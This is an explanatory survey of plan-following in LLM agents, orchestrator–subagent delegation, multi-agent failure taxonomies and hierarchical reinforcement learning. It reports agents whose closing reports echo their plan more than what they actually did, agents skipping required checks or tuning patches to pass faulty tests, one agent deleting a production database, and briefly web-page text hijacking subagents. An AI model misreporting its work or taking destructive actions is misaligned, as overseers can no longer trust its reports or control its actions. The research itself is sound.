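An agent may depart from its plan because it has lost track of it or because it has learned something that makes the plan obsolete. The taxi driver who takes the traveller to a suburban stop because the road is closed scores badly on compliance, even though he serves the traveller's goal well. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to put a pillow on the sofa and then look for a second one, but it found both on the same armchair and had no reason to search again.

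Several results support the charitable reading. GPT-5 mini mostly skipped reproduction where the bug was easy to find. When Liu and colleagues put patching before reproduction, agents often went back to the more sensible order. In 31 cases across the four models, a model fixed a bug without a plan but consistently failed with the standard one. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model then kept adjusting its patch to pass that test. The researchers warn that the models may have remembered some of these fixes from training. The losses from fixed plans on WebArena, and from step-by-step release in the larger models, also suggest that freedom to depart from a plan has some value.

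Other results are hard to explain as good judgement. Reminders raised agents' success rates, which should not have happened if agents left their plans only for good reasons. Models also skipped customer checks that were the purpose of the procedure, although they had discovered nothing that made the checks unnecessary.

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lapse in agents playing the strategy game Civilization VI. The agents were told to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. Such a check could have revealed 20 defeats in advance, but in 8 of them the agents did not check at all in the last 20 turns.

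The same agents wrote down what they intended to do over the next few turns. They carried out between 48% and 66% of these intentions within ten turns, depending on the model, with partly completed intentions counted as half. Andrews and colleagues, who had only 23 games, point out that this measure can't distinguish poor follow-through from sensible replanning. The compliance scores of Liu and colleagues and the step-matching of Oota and colleagues can't distinguish them either. A direct test would return to the moment when an agent left its plan, run one copy that continues as the agent chose and another that keeps to the plan, and compare the results. Shen and colleagues did something close to this when they trained their steering agent on the effects of interventions.

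The results suggest that each explanation accounts for some of the departures, and that the balance depends on the quality of the plan and the ability of the agent. The balance may also have shifted since these studies, neither of which tested the strongest models of 2026. Liu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini and three models of similar or earlier date, and Oota and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two fairly small open models.

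Newer models can have the opposite fault of following instructions that are out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 40 small programming projects. Each project had a file of conventions that its code no longer followed, such as an instruction to report messages with one command when every existing module used another. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. GPT-6 Sol rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those.

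Xu and Wu attribute the agents' preference for the documentation file over the existing code to how the scaffold presents them. The file appears as an instruction and the code as tool output, and developers train models to give instructions priority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of them. Adding one sentence that told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. These results show that agents can follow written guidance almost every time without any enforcement, and that a person who anticipates a conflict can change which text they follow. The tasks were short and concerned coding conventions, so the results do not show whether the same models would keep to a plan over hundreds of steps.

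In everyday use, a departure from the plan can also be hard to detect afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. An agent's closing report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions, and this share did not depend on whether a developer later had to correct the work.

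When the agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. A supervisor who compares only the plan with the report is therefore most likely to be misled in sessions where the agent departed furthest from the plan.

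## Orchestrators and subagents built from language models

An agent that departs from its own plan usually still has the plan and the user's request in its context, but a subagent may have neither. It works from instructions that an orchestrator wrote, and the orchestrator gets its information about the work mainly from the subagent's report. The instructions and the report are much shorter than the context and work they summarize, so either can omit something that matters to the user's purpose.

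In early systems, people fixed the agents' roles in advance, such as product manager and architect in a system for writing software. In the newer kind that *SwarmBench* (2026) defines, a single orchestrator plans the task, creates subagents as it needs them and combines their results. The subagents can use different models and tools, and several can work at once.

### One delegation from start to finish

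Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, describe every agent by four parts:

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

I is the instruction, including what counts as success. C is the context, T is the set of tools the agent may use, and M is the model that runs it. The orchestrator in their system can't open a file or a web page itself. It has only two actions, which are to delegate a subtask and to finish with an answer. A delegation goes as follows:

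1. The orchestrator reads the user's goal and the results so far, and decides on the next subtask.
2. It writes an instruction, selects the context the subagent will need, and picks the tools and the model.
3. A program starts a subagent with these four parts. The subagent knows nothing about the task except its instruction, its context and what it observes as it works.
4. The subagent returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and error messages if something failed.
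5. The orchestrator adds this report to its record, then delegates again or finishes.

For the orchestrator, delegating to a subagent is much like calling an option. The subagent may have taken fifty steps, but only its report enters the orchestrator's context. Designers want to keep the orchestrator's context short because models tend to become less reliable as their contexts grow. The arrangement also resembles Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, since neither level observes most of what the other does.

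With the model Gemini 3 Flash, AOrchestra solved 80% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, on the first attempt. It solved 53% of a set of command-line tasks and fixed 82% of the bugs it tried from SWE-bench Verified. The best other system with the same model reached 66%, 34% and 64%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, a simpler agent fixed 84% of the bugs, while AOrchestra fixed 76%.

### How a constraint disappears

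Suppose the wedding traveller writes to a travel service run by such a system: "Book my train for Saturday. I have to arrive by two, I can spend €40, and I'm bringing the cake, so I can't change trains." The orchestrator delegates the search for a train.

| Part | What the orchestrator supplies |
|---|---|
| Instruction | find the cheapest train that arrives by two |
| Context | the two cities, the date and the €40 limit |
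| Tools | a timetable search |
| Model | a small, cheap one |

A traveller carrying a wedding cake can take a direct train for €34 or a journey with two changes for €22. The subagent picks the second and reports, "Cheapest option €22, arrives 13:10," without mentioning the changes. The orchestrator finds no conflict with its instruction and buys the ticket, so the traveller has to change trains twice with the cake.

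The subagent achieved its subgoal exactly. The traveller's condition was still in the orchestrator's context, but the subagent did not mention changes in its report, so nothing prompted the orchestrator to look for a conflict. As with the assistant who booked the taxi to the station, the instruction allowed an outcome the traveller could not accept.

Purpose can also disappear at other points. If the orchestrator writes "sort out the train", the subagent has to guess whether to find a ticket or buy one. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle" some payment requests. The agent pays overdue tickets, although the user might have wanted it to reject them or just report them.

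A subagent can also have a complete instruction but lack a fact that another agent has already found. For example, one subagent may find that the direct line is closed on Saturday morning, but the orchestrator may not tell the subagent that books the ticket.

Errors can also enter through a subagent's report. For example, a subagent might look at a weekday timetable and report that the train runs on Saturday. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a chain of forecasting agents. The later agents did not check whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance, and the chain ended with a confident probability. It is hard for an orchestrator to notice this kind of mistake because the steps that would reveal it never enter its context.

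Even rare omissions add up. Suppose a request has five constraints, each has a 98% chance of being included in any handover, and omissions are independent. All five reach the subagent about 90% of the time. If that subagent delegates to another, all five reach the second about 82% of the time. If the orchestrator instead briefs twenty subagents that each need all five, the chance that every brief is complete is about 13%.

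### A team of a thousand agents

Large teams can still work very well. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. They have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy, so an orchestrator with subagents is the easier arrangement.

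The largest example comes from mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under a researcher's direction. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describe a second attempt, in which one lead agent had 999 helpers and no person steered the work. Under the prompt, the lead was to split the problem and assign the parts, and the helpers were to check with the lead if a task was unclear. The agents could claim tasks, share notes and log finished work in a common database.

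The team finished in 28.7 hours. It wrote roughly 2 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with about 6 billion the first time, and its proof was one-seventh as long. In the first attempts at the original proof, agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Agents could then look up what remained to be done without relying on a brief that might be incomplete or out of date.

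The task was also unusually hard to misunderstand. The agents wrote in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A formal statement in Lean specifies exactly what a helper has to prove, and the helper can't pass off an unfinished proof as finished. The agents also started with 59 intermediate milestones, 47 lemmas from the earlier proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route. Anthropic had so settled much of the strategy in advance, and the team knew that proving the milestones would serve the final goal. A travel request has no such checker, and travellers rarely write down everything they care about.

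Software is somewhere in between, because tests can check part of what the user wants. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) compared older and newer teams of agents at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Each team built the database program SQLite from scratch. Better coordination produced software of similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

### Training the orchestrator while the subagents stay fixed

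An orchestrator could learn to delegate better from the results of whole tasks, but it is hard to work out which decisions were responsible for a result. This is called the credit assignment problem. If ten subagents contribute to a wrong answer, the orchestrator may have divided the task badly, or one subagent may have misread a web page. In the second case, training every agent on the final result alone would also penalise the nine subagents that did their work well.

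Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI, avoids part of this problem. Its announcement describes an orchestrator that can direct up to 100 subagents over as many as 1,500 steps. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that only the orchestrator learns during training. The subagents are frozen copies of a model, and the training objective leaves out their steps. A given brief therefore leads to the same range of results throughout training, so if a new way of dividing tasks does better on average, the orchestrator's choices must be the reason. Freezing the subagents also removes the instability that managers face when their workers keep changing.

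The training tasks involve wide searches or several separate lines of reasoning, which are hard for one agent to finish within its step limit. The prompts include no instruction to work in parallel. Instead, training counts "critical steps", which include only the longest branch when several subagents run at once. An orchestrator that splits a 30-step job into three parallel 10-step jobs reduces that part of the count from 30 to 10, but starting two useless subagents alongside the 30-step job doesn't reduce it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) therefore interprets the measure as a way to credit the orchestrator for real progress and not for padding.

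This training makes an orchestrator relay a user's constraint to its subagents only if the final reward depends on it. If the reward for a travel task depended only on price and arrival time, an orchestrator could never mention the cake in its briefs and still receive the full reward.

Freezing the subagents also means that they never learn to work with the orchestrator. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that if developers deploy the updated model as both orchestrator and subagent, the orchestrator no longer has the subagents it trained with.

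*From Delegation to Coordination* instead trains the orchestrator and its subagents together. During training, a judge estimates whether each subagent's report helped the team, harmed it or made no clear difference. A helpful subagent isn't penalized if the team fails, and a harmful one isn't rewarded if the team succeeds. Subagents whose contribution is unclear share the team's result. This abandons Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, because a subagent can follow its instructions exactly and still get no credit if its report misled the orchestrator. The method depends on the judge, but judges often disagree about why a team failed.

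### What studies of failed runs have counted

Cemri and colleagues (2025) built a widely used classification of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It divides them into faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that, for an early version, expert annotators studied five systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that the collection later grew to 1,642 runs from seven systems, with a language model assigning the labels.

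*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses the same categories to classify failures in its own agents' runs. Misalignment between agents makes up 32.3% of those failures.

| Failure | Share |
|---|---|
| An agent disobeys the task specification | 11.8% |
| An agent approves a wrong result | 9.1% |
| An agent drifts away from its task | 7.4% |
| An agent fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| An agent stops too early | 6.2% |
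| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.8% |

Lost constraints may be more common than the low figure for withheld information suggests, because an annotator can easily miss an omission. For example, someone who read only the record of the train search would see that the subagent did what its instruction required. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without any error message, and that different language models attributed the failures to different causes even when they judged the same answers against the same correct ones. Shares like those in the table are therefore a better guide to which failures an observer can recognise than to how often each one occurs.

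These studies do not count how many of a user's constraints are missing from the briefs. An experimenter could measure this by putting a known constraint into each request, then checking each brief for it and testing whether the final result respects it. The difference between the two rates would show how often a subagent happens to satisfy a condition it never received.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, they compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can fail badly under a flawed structure. They also tried clearer roles and better orchestration, and neither was enough. Models have improved a great deal since then, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But a more capable subagent still can't act on a condition it never received and can't infer.

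### How errors grow in a team

Suppose n subagents work on separate subtasks, each makes an error with probability p, and any error that survives ruins the final result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this simple model to compare teams with and without a central check. If nobody checks the work, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an orchestrator catches a share d of the errors, the probability is

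1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

If four subagents each have an error rate of 5%, the team fails about 19% of the time without checks. An orchestrator that catches three-quarters of the errors reduces this to about 5%, the error rate of a single subagent.

The model assumes that errors are independent and that the orchestrator is equally likely to catch any of them. Neither assumption holds when the orchestrator leaves a constraint out of its instructions. Every subagent that needed the constraint may then make the same error, and the orchestrator will not catch these errors if it checks the work against those instructions.

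Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. In the table, error amplification compares the errors in a team's runs with those in a single agent's runs. The last column gives results for SWE-bench Verified.

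| Design | Error amplification | Extra tokens | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | none | 52.2% |
| Agents that work independently | 17.2 | 58% | 44.4% |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 4.4 | 285% | 50.6% |
| Agents that consult one another | 7.8 | 263% | 49.4% |
| An orchestrator with agents that also consult one another | 5.1 | 515% | 51.1% |

The amplification figures measure errors during a run, not failed tasks, so they don't show that an orchestrator makes a team about four times as reliable. On average in Kim and colleagues' results, independent agents failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, so independent agents were only about 1.2 times as likely to fail. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification did not significantly predict performance. They attribute the differences between designs mainly to the overhead and inefficiency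 of coordination.

The kind of task mattered much more. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. One subagent could read the news while another studied company filings, and neither needed the other's results. On a planning game where each step depended on the previous ones, the same design scored 50.3% lower than a single agent. Over all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Bacchus and Yang similarly concluded from their analysis of planning that a hierarchy helps most when its subtasks interact little.

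Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance when one agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Many current models score well above that level on these tests. However, the finding comes from teams of at most four agents on tasks that one agent could attempt, so it is little evidence about a job like the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where the team wrote far more in 29 hours than any single agent could have.

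### Fuller briefs, questions and independent checks

There are three main remedies for lost purpose, and they address different losses.

| Loss | Fuller brief | Subagent that can ask | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted constraint | prevents it | helps only if the subagent suspects a gap | helps if the checker has the user's request |
| Ambiguous scope | helps if the orchestrator notices the ambiguity | helps | helps before the subagent acts |
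| Missing context | prevents it | helps if the subagent gets stuck | helps if the checker has the missing fact |
| Overstated report | no effect | little effect | helps if the checker can examine the work |

The simplest way to write a fuller brief is to include the user's request word for word. This would have prevented the mistake with the cake by adding a few dozen tokens. When the request is a long conversation or a thick file, copying it takes many more tokens and brings back the long contexts that subagents were supposed to avoid. Ruan and colleagues call the two risks noisy over-sharing and harmful omission. When they trained their orchestrator on expert examples of dividing tasks and choosing instructions, context and tools, its first-attempt success on GAIA rose by 11.5%. This is evidence that better delegation helps, but it does not separate the effect of fuller context from that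 of better subtasks.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a subagent can pause at any point and send the orchestrator a message with its progress, a request and the evidence for that request. The request may be for a different subgoal, more context, another tool or more steps. The orchestrator then either ends the subagent's work or revises its brief and lets it continue with its memory intact.

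In most earlier systems, the orchestrator can change a brief only after the subagent has finished. Feng and colleagues show why this is often too late. Suppose a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and the orchestrator has to respond within δ steps to prevent damage. If a subagent needs at least H steps to work coherently, then

probability of responding in time ≤ δ / H

whenever δ is smaller than H. The reason is that only problems in the last δ steps come close enough to the end. If a subagent works for 40 steps and the orchestrator has to respond within 5, it will be in time for at most one problem in eight.

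On research, digital assistance and software tasks, this system's success rate was on average 9.1% higher than the strongest alternative's in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 55%. Each question interrupts the subagent and takes up some of the orchestrator's attention, but Feng and colleagues report a better overall balance of cost and performance. The questions also provide training data. If a subagent asks what its subgoal means, the orchestrator can learn to write clearer subgoals, unless the question arose because the user had changed the request.

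However, a subagent asks questions only when it notices a problem. The instruction to find the cheapest train was clear and feasible, so the subagent had no reason to ask. Questions are therefore a poor remedy for incomplete briefs that seem complete, though they work well when the gaps are obvious.

An independent check can flag an action even when the subagent has no doubts about it. She et al. built ProvenanceGuard, which examines each action before the agent takes it. It checks whether the tool suits the task, whether each detail of the action comes from the user's request or earlier results, and whether the request has another plausible meaning. For example, it should stop an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him.

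They used 11 different models to compare the system with a language model that only judged whether an action was acceptable. On runs with misaligned actions, the system's average error rate was 2.1% on one set of tests, compared with 44.3% for the simpler judge, and 18.7% on another, compared with 32.4%. On the second set, the system also interrupted 13% of the runs that were succeeding, while the judge interrupted 31.2%. The system needs several extra model calls for every action, though using smaller models can reduce the added computation.

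These tests involved single agents, and delegation adds two difficulties. First, false alarms add up across subagents. If each of twenty subagents had a 13% chance of an unnecessary interruption, about 94% of tasks would have at least one. Second, a checker that treats the orchestrator's instruction as the request will approve the €22 ticket, since the purchase matches that instruction in every detail. The checker needs the traveller's own words and the timetable entry with the two changes, which the subagent left out of its report.

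Checking only at the end requires fewer checks, but by then the orchestrator may have done something it can't undo, such as buying a nonrefundable ticket. A checker can also be too strict. Shen and colleagues think their verifier repeatedly rejected answers because it gave too much weight to its role of admitting only those that were beyond doubt.

### Whether a subagent should obey the orchestrator or the user

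Suppose the orchestrator does pass on the traveller's request, along with its own instruction to buy the cheapest ticket. The two conflict, so the subagent could buy the €22 ticket, as the orchestrator instructed, or the €34 ticket, because the traveller can't change trains.

Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, in which a subsystem's goals agree with higher-level goals, from horizontal alignment, in which subsystems' goals agree with each other. This case has two vertical links, one from the user to the orchestrator and one from the orchestrator to the subagent. Each link can seem sound by itself, even though the €22 ticket does not serve the traveller. Looking for a cheap train serves the traveller's wish to stay under €40, and buying the ticket serves the search for a cheap train.

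A subagent has good reasons to obey the orchestrator. The orchestrator may have information the subagent lacks, such as a later message in which the traveller wrote that a friend would bring the cake by car. Subagents can also conflict if each acts on its own reading of the request. If one has already booked a €10 taxi, assuming the train would cost €22, and another buys the €34 ticket, the total comes to €44. Vertical alignment with the user would then have undermined the team's horizontal alignment and put the traveller over her budget.

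Security is another reason for a subagent to keep to its instruction. An outsider can put false statements about what the user really wants on a web page, and can more easily take over a subagent that abandons its instruction whenever it reads one.

However, the orchestrator has authority only because the user gave it a task, and the traveller never authorised it to drop her condition. If every subagent obeys, a single mistake by the orchestrator spreads to all of them. A subagent that compares its instruction with the original request can catch the mistake. This check matters most when an action is hard to undo, as in Siu and colleagues' example of an agent that deleted a production database to free up space.

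Current designs differ on this question. In Feng and colleagues' system, subagents may propose changes, but the orchestrator decides because it has a view of the whole task. The design by She and colleagues measures every action against the user's request. *From Delegation to Coordination* rewards subagents for contributing to the final answer, which favours the user's purpose as far as the judge can recognise it.

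The choice becomes harder when the agents work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that have separate principals, the people or organisations they act for. The same act can be faithful to one principal and fail another, so an appeal to "the user's purpose" does not settle a case with two users. For example, if the traveller's agent asks a rail company's agent for the best ticket, the answer may suit the company but not the traveller.

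When there is only one user, much of the disagreement disappears if a subagent acts only when both the instruction and the user's request permit it, and otherwise stops and asks. The user's request rules out the cheap ticket because of the cake, and the instruction rules out the direct one because it isn't the cheapest, so the subagent would buy neither. It would not need to decide whose judgement was better. False evidence about the user's wishes could still make it stop, but could not make it do anything the orchestrator had not asked for.

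Under this rule, the subagent must have the user's constraints, so designers would have to give up some information hiding. Someone must also answer the subagent's questions. The orchestrator can do so if it merely forgot a condition, but if it insists on its instruction, only the user can resolve the conflict. In a large team, questions to the user would have to be rare. The 999 helpers on the second Fermat proof had instructions to take their questions to the lead agent. If one in a hundred had asked a person instead each hour, that person would have had to answer nearly 300 questions in 29 hours.

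## What would count as a separable strategic layer

An orchestrator and its subagents exchange text, so a person can read and rewrite an instruction before a subagent acts on it. Many other agents have no such text. A single neural network may turn each observation directly into an action, and anyone who wants to take over its strategy must first find out whether it has a strategy distinct from the rest of its behaviour.

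A separable strategic layer is a part of an agent that holds its longer-range choices and governs its actions, and that people can read and change without rebuilding the rest. Four tests, each harder to pass than the one before, measure how close an agent comes to having one:

1. Reading: an observer can tell from the agent's internal workings what it will pursue over a longer period.
2. Control: changing that part of the agent changes its actions to match.
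3. Persistence: a choice stays in force over many actions.
4. Replacement: someone else can make these choices from now on, while the rest of the agent works as before.

An agent can pass the reading test and fail the control test. A taxi's indicator light lets the driver behind predict a turn, but switching the light on doesn't turn the taxi. To pass the control test, the agent's new actions must also match the change made to it, because almost any interference alters behaviour. For example, covering the taxi driver's eyes would change the route, but it wouldn't direct the taxi to a place the passenger had chosen.

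To count as separable, a strategic layer must set a goal that persists while the lower layer works out how to reach it, as a taxi passenger names a destination and leaves the steering to the driver. A passenger who calls out "left a bit, now straight" every second controls the taxi, but she has taken over the driver's job. The strategic layer must also be replaceable, and a single successful change is not enough to show this. The driver has to be able to handle whatever destinations a new passenger is likely to name, including ones that no earlier passenger chose.

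### A thermostat, a chess player and a manager

The table applies the tests to a thermostat, a chess player who plays every move from habit, without any plans, and a manager-worker system.

| Test | Thermostat set to 20°C | Chess player who follows habits | Manager and worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | the dial shows the target | someone who knows the habits can predict an attack | the manager's output is the subgoal |
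| Control | turning the dial to 22°C warms the room | there is no plan to change | depends on whether the worker follows its subgoals |
| Persistence | the target stays while the boiler switches on and off | the attack lasts, but the player picks each move afresh | depends on how often the manager chooses |
| Replacement | a person or a phone app can set the dial | a new plan would need new habits | works if the worker has practised the new subgoals |

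The thermostat passes every test, even though it can hold a target but cannot choose one. The tests therefore show whether an agent has a part where a longer-range choice can be made, but not who makes it. A person who wants to keep choosing the strategy herself would ideally have an agent with a part whose target she can set and the agent cannot.

The chess player may look much more strategic. Suppose he advances his pawns on whichever side his opponent has castled, and moves a rook to any file that opens. Over fifteen moves, these habits can produce what looks like a planned attack. But if a coach tells him to switch to the other side of the board, he has no plan to replace. The coach would have to overrule him move by move or retrain many separate habits. A player with a plan could play different moves in the same position, depending on her plan.

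A manager-worker system has an explicit upper level, but that doesn't guarantee that it passes these tests. Some robots that take commands in words come close to failing the control test, because the command is readable but only weakly influences the final movement. A system can also fail the persistence test, as did the option-critic agents that performed about as well when they had to choose a new option at every step. Physical Intelligence's robots come closer to passing the replacement test, because a person can replace the upper level and give the lower level its commands step by step.

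### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

An agent can act with great foresight and have no upper level at all. In a Markov decision process where the agent observes the whole state, some optimal policy always chooses its action from the present state alone. If V\*(s) is the best expected return from state s, that policy picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV\*(s′)]

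Here p is the probability of each next state s′ and r is the immediate reward. The argument has four steps:

1. The present state contains everything about the past that affects the future.
2. The best return available from that state is therefore the same whatever the agent was trying to do before.
3. The best action depends only on its immediate reward and on the value of the states it may lead to.
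4. A list with one action for each state can therefore be optimal, and it needs no record of a plan or subgoal.

Suppose the wedding traveller is at home with €40, reaching the hall earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and later rewards are not discounted. The bus would get her to the station with €37, which has a value of 1 because she can still buy her ticket. A taxi would leave her there with €25, which has a value of 0. The list therefore contains the entry "at home with €40, take the bus". An agent that follows this entry gives up a comfortable taxi to save money for a ticket. But the foresight was needed to work out the list, and no part of the agent holds a plan while it waits for the bus.

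A traveller who follows a plan and one who follows the list may behave identically in every situation unless someone intervenes. Replacing "the wedding" with "my aunt's house" in the first traveller's plan redirects everything she does afterwards. The list has no entry for a destination, so redirecting the second traveller means rewriting the list state by state.

The argument proves that a good flat policy exists, but not that training will find one, that it will be small enough to store, or that any particular agent is flat. The proof also applies only if the agent observes the whole state. If the traveller can't check her purse, she has to remember what she has spent. An agent with a memory could store a plan in it, but it could also store only facts about the past.

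### Twenty thousand steps without a manager

Many researchers long expected that long tasks would require a hierarchy in practice, whatever was possible in theory. OpenAI (2018) said it had shared this belief when it began training OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's bases in games that last about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

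*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version of the system, in which one neural network with a memory chose the actions and a separate copy of it controlled each hero. No part of the network was designed to set subgoals for another. The system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting games that its opponents abandoned.

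The training made distant rewards count. Berner and colleagues measure how far ahead the agent takes rewards into account by the horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. A discount of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When they continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, it won more often, up to the longest they tried, which were between 6 and 12 minutes. Yet the learning algorithm traced errors back through only 16 steps at a time, about two seconds of play. The network also learned to estimate future reward, so an action could get credit as soon as it improved the estimate, long before the reward arrived.

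The play looked strategic. OpenAI reported that an early version repeatedly traded its own team's safest part of the map for control of the enemy's. Professional players had adopted the same tactic only a few years before.

OpenAI Five learned with some outside structure. Hand-written rules decided which items the heroes bought, and the reward included signals such as kills and resources as well as victory. The game also hides much of the map from each team, so the theorem about flat policies doesn't apply directly, and the network's memory could have held something like a plan. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) could predict some of its objectives from that memory 30 to 90 seconds ahead, but this bears only on the reading test. OpenAI Five does show that an agent can win a long strategic game without a built-in upper level.

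### What the manager contributed to four robot tasks

If flat agents can do so much, a built-in upper level may not be the reason a hierarchical agent succeeds. Nachum, Tang and colleagues investigated this in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), a year after HIRO, the manager-worker system that relabels old subgoals. They used four tasks for the simulated four-legged "ant". The robot had to reach a target itself in two of them, Ant Maze and Ant Push, and push a small block to a target in the other two. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary flat agents made almost no progress.

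The gap could have several causes. A manager that chooses once every ten steps has fewer decisions to make, which could make learning easier. It also sends the robot in one direction for ten steps at a time, which could help it explore more widely. And choosing a goal such as "two metres east" may work better for both learning and exploration than choosing forces for eight joints.

In HIRO, a single number sets how many steps each subgoal covers, both when the manager learns from experience and when the robot collects it. Nachum and colleagues used a separate number for each and varied them independently. For learning, having the manager's records cover more than one step mattered in Ant Maze and Ant Push, but longer records brought no consistent further gain. For collecting experience, holding a subgoal longer tended to help in every task except Ant Maze. But even a manager that set a new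 subgoal at every step often made some progress, so persistence could not explain the whole gap.

They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. The shadow chose joint forces directly, without subgoals. It trained on a mix of experience, 70% its own and 30% the hierarchical agent's. If the manager's subgoals made the task easier to learn, the shadow should have fallen behind even with good experience to learn from. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze.

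The shadow needed one adjustment to do this. Its value estimates worked best when they used the actual rewards from three steps, instead of one, before relying on a prediction. This adjustment wasn't enough for a flat agent that had only its own experience, so the hierarchical agent's experience was essential.

Nachum and colleagues therefore looked for ways to get such experience without a manager. In one method, a flat agent that pursued the task took turns with another that walked to randomly chosen places. In the other, five flat agents pursued the task, and one was picked at random to act for each stretch. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. Switching at every step was usually worse than letting one agent continue for a while.

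They concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from better exploration, but they limit this conclusion to the designs and tasks they tested. All their managers chose at fixed intervals, and they did not test whether a hierarchy helps an agent transfer its skills to new tasks, which is one of the main reasons for building one. Their alternatives also kept some division of labour. Merging the separate networks into one consistently worsened performance, so separate parts can help even if none of them directs the others.

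A manager may thus be valuable mainly while an agent is learning. Once the hierarchical agent has found its way around the maze, a flat agent can learn to do almost the same from the hierarchical agent's experience. But a supervisor could send the hierarchical agent to a different corner by changing its subgoal, while the flat agent has no input for a subgoal. Success rates on the original task don't measure this difference.

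### A planner that may not be planning

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) prompted a similar dispute in 2025. It solves puzzles without moving through a world, so its levels differ only in how often they update their internal states. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow module for "abstract planning" and a fast one for detailed computation. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed. The slow module then uses the result to update once, and the cycle repeats. The model reads its answer from the slow module's state.

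HRM, with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. To look for signs that HRM's modules had taken on different roles, Wang and colleagues measured the effective number of independent directions in which each module's state varied. After training on Sudoku, it was about 90 for the slow state and 30 for the fast one, while in an untrained copy both were close to 41. They stress that this evidence is correlational and does not show that the hierarchy is necessary.

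ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested that in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles, which the organisers considered impressive for its size. They then replaced its two modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard network behind language models) with the same number of parameters. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning, and HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

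HRM's refinement loop, which feeds the model's result back in for improvement up to 16 times, mattered far more. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of this gain came from refining during training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass in the test.

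In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the size of the fast one. The resulting model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and it ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

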